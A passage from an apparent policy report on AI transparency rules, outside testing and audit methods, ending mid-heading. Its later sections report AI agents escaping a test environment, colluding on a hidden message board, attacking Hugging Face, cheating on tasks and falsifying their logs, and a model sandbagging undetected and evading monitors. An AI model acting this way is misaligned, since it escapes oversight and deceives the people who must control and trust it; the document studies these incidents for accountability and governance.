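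If the office agent's developer rents its model from another company, it would get several of the facts it needs, including the context length and the model's ancestry. The description of the architecture may be less helpful. Twenty words are enough to write "transformer with 22 blocks, each used twice for every token", but the example on the form is "a transformer architecture", and a model developer that followed that example would leave out the loops. The parameter ranges are also too broad to distinguish the largest models by size, because the top range starts at a trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fall in the same range as a model twice its size.

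The Act itself appears to entitle these firms to more. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the facts they must receive and doesn't mention ranges. The ranges resemble a request from industry. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers said that parameter counts and descriptions of how a model's architecture departs from standard practice were trade secrets, and proposed size bands instead. According to Euronews (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while civil society organisations and small companies had limited access.

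The companies got only part of what they wanted. They had also proposed replacing descriptions of all tests and results with a general statement about testing, and had objected to repeating evaluations every six months. The finished code requires detailed results for the most powerful models and, in most cases, an updated report every six months for each company's most capable models.

### The Model Report

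Those requirements come from the code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers models with "systemic risk". A company that has signed the code must prepare a Model Report before it puts such a model on the European market. The report has to contain:

- a high-level description of the architecture, training and abilities, and how these differ from the company's other models
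- the rules the model should follow, including its system prompt
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would stop holding
- all test results relevant to those risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
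- available reports from outside evaluators
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of AI to do it

This is close to the safety case that Feakins and colleagues want, and it resolves several questions that system cards leave open. For example, it includes the conditions under which the argument would fail, so the AI Office knows in advance what would make an old claim out of date.

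The report must also cover changes that affect risks more widely. The code gives two examples that bear on hidden reasoning: new architectures that materially improve on the state of the art, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. So if OpenAI did add loops to Astra, the AI Office should learn more about them than the public has.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. It can also ask for a detailed description of the architecture, which the company must keep for at least ten years. Companies must publish a summary for the public only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but it need not mention architecture.

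Serious incidents have their own deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### What the public learned about Astra's training

The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained a model on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model entered the European market. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, private datasets from partners, conversations with users who had not opted out, and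 text written by other AI models.

The summary contains nothing about Astra's architecture or number of parameters. It gives the amount of training text only as the top range on the form, which would also fit DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two much older models. Outsiders therefore can't use the summary to estimate Astra's training compute.

It is more useful on the model's ancestry. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, but that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated some of its training data. A tester who knew of a behavioral flaw in GPT-5.6 would have a reason to check Astra for it.

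Astra was also one of the first major models to appear after the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for new models took effect in August 2025, but that the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Confidentiality makes this enforcement hard to follow from outside. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for Astra's exact depth, and the public might never learn of the request or the answer.

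### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025) gives the public more documents but regulators less detail. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is about ten times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, secure unreleased weights and manage the use of models inside the company. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

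Every developer the law covers must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic contents are similar to those of Perault's fact sheet: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

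Neither document has to describe the model's architecture, parameter count or training compute. California requires less on this point than the 20 words in the European form.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of what an ordinary customer worries about. The term covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A leak of one company's files would fall far below these thresholds, so the office agent's customers would not get test results on leaks under this law.

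Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to give a reason for each kind of omission in the GPT-4 report, so readers could have seen which omissions were commercial and which were for safety.

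A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or one of the catastrophic harms. Under the European code, a company must report a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt. When a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

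Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents.

Finally, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives precise claims some legal weight but also gives companies a reason to prefer vague ones that nobody can disprove.

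*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach of SB 53 on the grounds that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules but could be too late if they wait. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The study calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

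Critics doubt that California can do much to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify it, which leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The two assessments are compatible, because the law requires documents that an inspector could check but does little to provide inspectors.

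According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incidents rather than on how developers build their models. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, a shorter deadline than SB 53's.

### Federal testing under unpublished rules

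A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). In October, Conner noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026).

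Government testers may learn a great deal about a model this way, and there are good reasons to keep some of their methods secret. But if a developer advertises that its model "went through federal testing", customers can't tell which properties the government tested, what result would have counted as a failure, or whether a failure would have delayed the release. The government could publish the scope of the tests and the consequences of failing them while keeping the test questions secret.

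Members of Congress have proposed public disclosure rules. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). If that ban covered SB 53, the public could lose documents it already receives, so the bill's value would depend on how its own requirements compared with SB 53's.

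In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look at this practice. Using AI this way can speed up development and leave people checking less of it, but a description of the finished model would show neither effect. Companies that follow the European code must already tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and Anthropic has voluntarily published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI. A federal rule could require comparable figures from every large developer.

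### Who should see each kind of detail

Everyone should be able to see each detail in the table below unless publishing it would help attackers or give away valuable methods. Several of these recommendations go further than current law. None of the American or European rules described here requires developers to tell the public how deeply a model can reason without writing anything down, what an agent remembers, or whether copies of a model communicate in readable text.

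| Kind of detail | Public | Customers and firms building on the model | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input types, context length, memory, channels between copies, rules for switching models | Full description | Full description | Full description |
| Opaque serial depth | Multiple of an open-weight model's depth | Same as the public | Exact figure and calculation |
| Ancestry | Names of earlier public models | Also known faults that may carry over | Also unreleased models |
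| Total parameters and training compute | Range | Range | Exact figures |
| Attention design and training methods | General type | General type | Details on request |
| Test results | Rates, settings, versions and number of attempts | Also results for the settings they use | Also logs and random samples |
| Dangerous test questions | Harmless examples | Harmless examples | All questions, under secure conditions |
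| Filters and monitors | Purpose, coverage, error rates and known gaps | Also any settings they control | Also exact rules and instructions |
| Security of the weights | Kinds of attacker the company prepares for | Same as the public | Detailed controls |
| Serious incidents | Account of the cause and the remedy once it is safe to publish | Immediate warning if affected | Full report within days |
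| Use of AI to build AI | Share of research work done by AI and how people oversee it | Same as the public | Also internal risk assessments and plans |

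## Having outsiders check the claims

A regulator who receives the monitor's exact instructions still has to take the developer's word that the monitor runs on every job. An outsider has to check this, and what they can establish depends mostly on what the company lets them see. The table lists five ways of checking, from weakest to strongest, using the office agent as the example.

| Way of checking | Access it needs | What it could confirm about the office agent | How it can mislead |
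|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | None | The claim states a setting and a threshold, and its figures agree with one another | A false report can be perfectly consistent |
| Testing through the public interface | A customer account | How often the product leaks a file today | Filters hide what the model would do without them, and the developer can change either at any time |
| Testing with special access | An unreleased version, the chain of thought, or safeguards switched off | What the model attempts when nothing blocks it | The version on sale may differ from the one tested |
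| Inspecting code and records | Source code, weights, logs and staff | How many times the model runs its blocks, and what the monitor caught | The company may choose the records, and may run different code |
| Technical proof | Signed statements from hardware, or mathematical proofs | A customer's request ran on the same program that the testers examined | The right program can still leak files |

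Technical proof is the strongest method only for establishing which program ran. A few hundred well-designed attacks provide better evidence of whether the agent leaks files.

### What an ordinary account can reveal

A customer could repeat the developer's 300 attacks on the office agent without anyone's permission. If no file leaked, the customer would know that the product had resisted the attacks that day, but not whether the model had ignored the hidden instructions or the approved list had blocked the transfers.

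Public access can also reveal a little about architecture. In its last step, a transformer multiplies the final token's list of *d* numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only *d* independent ways, because they all come from the same *d* numbers. A tester who collects the scores for more than *d* different prompts can therefore work out *d*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this method to find values of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models, at a cost of under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use.

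*d* is one of the least useful facts to recover for judging hidden reasoning, because doubling it barely changes a model's opaque serial depth. The method does not reveal how many blocks a model has or how often it runs them.

### Testing with safeguards switched off

Special access lets testers study a model apart from its safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to attack. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers turned off the model's cybersecurity classifiers, which exist to block such behaviour, and used other AI models to simulate the surroundings so that Astra could do no real harm. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A customer testing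 the public product might have seen the classifiers block Astra without learning what it would have done otherwise.

Test results also depend on what testers can do to the model. For tests of monitorability, Redwood Research describes several levels of effort. At the lowest, testers tell the model to complete a forbidden task without being caught. At higher levels, they refine the instructions and then train the model to evade the monitor. Testers who can only write prompts can't do this training, so a model that hides its ability to evade the monitor from them may pass.

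Redwood also suggests auditing games, in which investigators try to diagnose faults that researchers have deliberately built into a model. Because the researchers know what the faults are, they can also use the game to judge how good the investigators are.

### The UK institute's hardest network

On 1 December 2026, the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself, and Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

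Unlike the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no weak route planted for models to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether a model could find a way in and use it without help, on a network whose designers had worked through the likely threats and had its security reviewed. The models ran with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled and without internet access.

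| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used those figures, but a typical run took three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also corrects the claim that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. People spent the five months building the network, and nobody measured how long human attackers would need.

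Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. The method that gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean set of tests also gives a lower limit on the success rate here. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. This figure does not apply to company networks in general, because all twelve runs attacked the same network, and repeating the test there would not show how the model does on others.

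The comparison over time is still informative. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range with a planted route. The AI Security Institute reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute calls Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot say by how much.

### The setup error and the "Critical" rating

The institute misconfigured the Zero Energy range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

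The error matters for the rating that OpenAI had given its own models. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when told only the goal. The institute says its results, which bear mainly on the second condition, support the rating. Zero Energy is considerable evidence for this but not proof, because the models had to find a route nobody had planted but began with a foothold, so they arguably did not attack from start to finish. The institute also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

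Evidence on the first condition is weaker. Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, tested the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The two assessments are consistent because meeting either condition is enough for the rating.

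Several features of the range limit how far the result applies to a real company. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether staff would have caught the models. Its network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

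The test did not cover the product that customers use. The AI Security Institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results confirm OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous the model is without safeguards. A company buying an agent needs someone to check a separate claim, that the safeguards are good enough.

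### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the test as a routine evaluation of the hacking ability of a research model it used only internally. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. Fortune (2026) reported that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis the same day.

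The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks may be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a place to leave one another messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the program that scored their work operated. They believed it would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

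This unplanned channel carried text, which is why the investigators could read so much of what had happened.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI at first invited the three investigators for two days. They ended up spending six days in its offices, over three visits, and by the end OpenAI had given them:

- about 1.2 million entries from the main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their full chains of thought
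- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, worth roughly $400,000.

The extra visits changed the findings. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage in a project, but they then learned it was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers.

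Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the records were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor who receives a selection of records can often do something similar, by taking items from one source and checking whether the matching records appear in another.

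The restrictions were substantial too. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Both became public through OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

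The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each set of data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published analysis, except a description of the analysis's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report, and withheld some details of how the internal model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than most outside reports tell them.

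### When the records themselves are unreliable

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions. Each looked like a small, obvious experiment. The investigators found no sign of larger tampering, but they acknowledge that successful tampering would be hard to see. Anyone inspecting an AI system's logs therefore has to allow for the possibility that the system has altered them.

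A second weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. The model was made by OpenAI, the company under investigation, and had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but are not confident that they would have. Rechecking a sample with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution, if OpenAI had allowed its data to be shared outside the company.

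The investigation is strong evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned during one week, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's training produced models that behaved this way. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to have parts of that data removed and the model retrained to see whether its behaviour changes. That would require a company to use far more computing and reveal far more confidential information than six days of visits would.

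### Attestation

Even if an inspector reads the office agent's code and finds that the monitor covers every job, the developer could run different code the next day. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it, is meant to let outsiders detect such a change.

The best-known example for AI is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. It works roughly as follows:

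1. Apple adds a fingerprint of each software release to a public log that it can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole program, and changing a single character of the program gives a completely different one.
2. When a server starts, a security chip inside it calculates the fingerprint of the software that is loading.
3. The chip signs that fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves it.
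4. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. If either fails, it sends nothing.

Outside researchers can download the software Apple releases for Private Cloud Compute and look for flaws. Apple has published the source code of some important parts of it and offers rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious discoveries. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute. A phone that connects to a server after such a change can confirm that the server is running a version of the software Apple has published, but this check doesn't show whether the new model gives safer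 answers than the old one.

The developer's safety case for the office agent assumes that users get the same system the testers had, and attestation could support that assumption. The testers would publish the fingerprint of the version they attacked, and each customer's computer would refuse to connect to any other version. Customers could then tell that a result of no leaks in 300 attacks applied to the version they were using, and an unannounced change to the monitor would change the fingerprint. Attestation would show only that the monitor was the same one the testers examined, not that it worked well.

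The method also depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. These include attestation keys, which can be used to sign false statements. The attack did not cover Apple's chips, but it is a serious concern when the company making the claim also owns the building where the servers are.

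### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company use mathematics, rather than trust in a chip, to prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the model with those weights on the customer's prompt gives that answer. The customer's computer checks the proof without repeating the calculation.

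A short proof can cover billions of steps because the software rewrites the whole calculation as a statement that two polynomials are equal. If the company cheated in even one step, the polynomials would differ, and two different polynomials of degree *D* can have the same value at no more than *D* points. The check compares them at a point chosen at random from *N* possibilities, so:

chance that a false proof passes ≤ *D*/*N*

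If *D* is a billion and *N* is 10⁷⁶, which is a realistic size, the chance is at most 10⁻⁶⁷. Extra random numbers mixed into the proof prevent it from revealing the weights.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. If proving time grew in proportion to active parameters, proving a run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take nearly an hour. In 2025, *zkGPT* cut the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds, more than a hundred times faster than two earlier systems. That is rapid progress, but a chatbot normally answers in a second or two. A company could more realistically prove a random sample of its answers, chosen by someone else after the company had sent them.

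These proofs also usually hide less than a developer might want. The customer's computer needs a description of the calculation it is checking, so most systems keep the weights secret but reveal the architecture. OpenAI could not use one of these systems to prove how deep Astra is without also showing whether it has loops. Other methods also hide the architecture, but they require more computation.

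Checking claims about architecture is part of the wider problem of verifying a model's properties, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as unsolved. An inspector with the weights and code can easily confirm an architecture, but doing so without access to either is difficult. Progress since 2024 includes proofs that need less computation and Redwood's call for outsiders to verify depth figures by interviewing staff. The interviews could start now, but they would produce testimony rather than the near certainty of a proof. OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 has so far had neither kind of check.

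Even a complete proof that required little compute would establish only that a known program produced a given output. If the office agent follows a hidden instruction and sends a file to a stranger, the developer could still supply a valid proof that its own model made the decision.

### Who audits, and who pays

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, apart from the free computing. But Wijk and colleagues say that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The UK institute has public funding, but it also needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

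A rule that gives auditors a right of access would weaken this pressure. The European code of practice partly does this by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). Sharing records of the kind OpenAI shared in August is still largely voluntary.

AVERI, a nonprofit launched in January 2026, is trying to set common standards for auditing. Its founder is Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief and the lead author of the 2020 paper on verifiable claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with more than 30 other researchers, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It argues that publishing more documents cannot replace such audits, because many relevant details are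 legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for describing how thorough an audit was. At Level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time. The Decoder describes this as roughly today's practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. At Level 4, auditors verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The result would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries.

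Both outside checks on OpenAI fall well short of Level 4. The UK institute spent four days in November testing a version that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues saw far more of the company's records than most outsiders do, but they relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Either check might have failed to expose deliberate deception by OpenAI. There is no evidence that the company tried to deceive the evaluators, and both checks produced findings that were uncomfortable for it.

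An audit's level describes its depth, not its result, so a customer who saw "audited to Level 1" on the office agent's website would learn little about leaks. The label could even reassure people who don't know that three higher levels exist. Customers also couldn't tell from it who chose the auditor. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies and a company that insures AI risks. Brundage presents the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That may well be true, but a body that sets standards for those employers will have to show that its donors have no say in those standards.

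The METR and Redwood analysis is a good example of how to handle such conflicts because it states the terms of the work alongside the findings. An audit of the office agent could do the same in half a page. It would name who chose the auditor and who paid, list the questions the developer ruled out and the data it refused to share, and say whether the developer could cut or delay the report.

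## How the companies' disclosures compare

Outside investigations of AI companies are still rare, so most readers have to judge a model from the documents its developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked 13 companies against the same 100 questions. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products can run on. The 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), DeepSeek, Alibaba and IBM, but not Moonshot AI.

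The table shows the results for one flagship model from each company in 2025. The last column adds evidence from 2026. Some of it comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded companies on evidence gathered by 3 June.

| Company and model scored in 2025 | Detailed architecture | Risk results at release | Code and prompts for repeating risk tests | Outside evaluators named | Newer evidence from 2026 |
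|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | No | Yes | No | Yes | September: the GPT-6 Astra card appeared on release day and reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | September: the Mythos 5.1 card reported more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than recent Claude models gave |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | No | No | No | October: the Gemini 4 Argon report described a training mistake and its effects |
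| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | No | No | No | June: reviewers noted more internal and outside tests, but none of manipulation |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | No | August: Grok 4.6 came with the first extensive card for a Grok model |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | No | No | No | The DeepSeek-V4 report described the architecture in detail but listed no section on safety |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | No | No | No | June: a reviewer praised its openness about misaligned behaviour |
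| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Moonshot AI | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | July: details of Kimi K3's architecture followed after sales began. October: Moonshot published results with and without a safeguard for K3.1 Pro |

All eight companies in the 2025 index kept a change log. DeepSeek, Meta and xAI did not explain how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for a customer to match a test result to the version in use.

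OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot all published unwelcome results in 2026, but some admissions could hurt the company more than others. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that the model could go undetected when it deliberately underperformed in tests, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Customers could hold that against Astra, so it is better evidence of candour than Google's admission, which concerned a small training run that contributed to no product.

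The outside evaluators a company names are not necessarily independent. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit the independence of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had used a model widely before outside testing finished, so a card published on release day can come too late for the model's first users.

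### Open weights and safety testing

All five open-weight developers in the 2025 index described their architecture in detail, and none of the eight closed developers did. The fifth open-weight developer was AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses.

The opposite pattern, that closed developers publish more safety testing, is much weaker. Only four companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have closed models, and the other two, AI21 Labs and IBM, have open weights. On the index's five questions about risk, open-weight developers scored 40% on average and closed ones 28%.

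The pattern does hold for the best-known companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google averaged 47% on those questions, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 13%. But Google scored only 20%, the same as DeepSeek and Meta. xAI scored zero on both the architecture and the risk questions, so a closed company may publish neither kind of information.

A company's customers may explain how much it discloses better than its release policy does. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer's model is closed. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model also takes on the model's risks, and so asks harder questions than an individual user does. Selling to businesses does not guarantee a high score, however, since Amazon, the fourth company in this group, scored only 39 out of 100.

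Open weights also don't guarantee that outsiders can reproduce a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. People can inspect the architecture of such a model without knowing what text it was trained on.

### How the index turns documents into a score

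The index has 34 questions about the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and release, and 36 are about its use after release. Each question is worth one point, which a company earns for architecture, for example, by publishing a detailed description, and for safeguards by publishing measurements of their effect.

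Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and IBM, wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. The index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, from public sources. Two team members then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct or add to its report, and scores rose by nearly 10 points on average at this stage.

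IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each, just below Mistral with 18.

The large American developers scored close together in the middle, from Meta's 31 to Anthropic's 46. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much the same information. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did, except on rewards for finding flaws and on the deletion of user data. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

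Seven companies declined to take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

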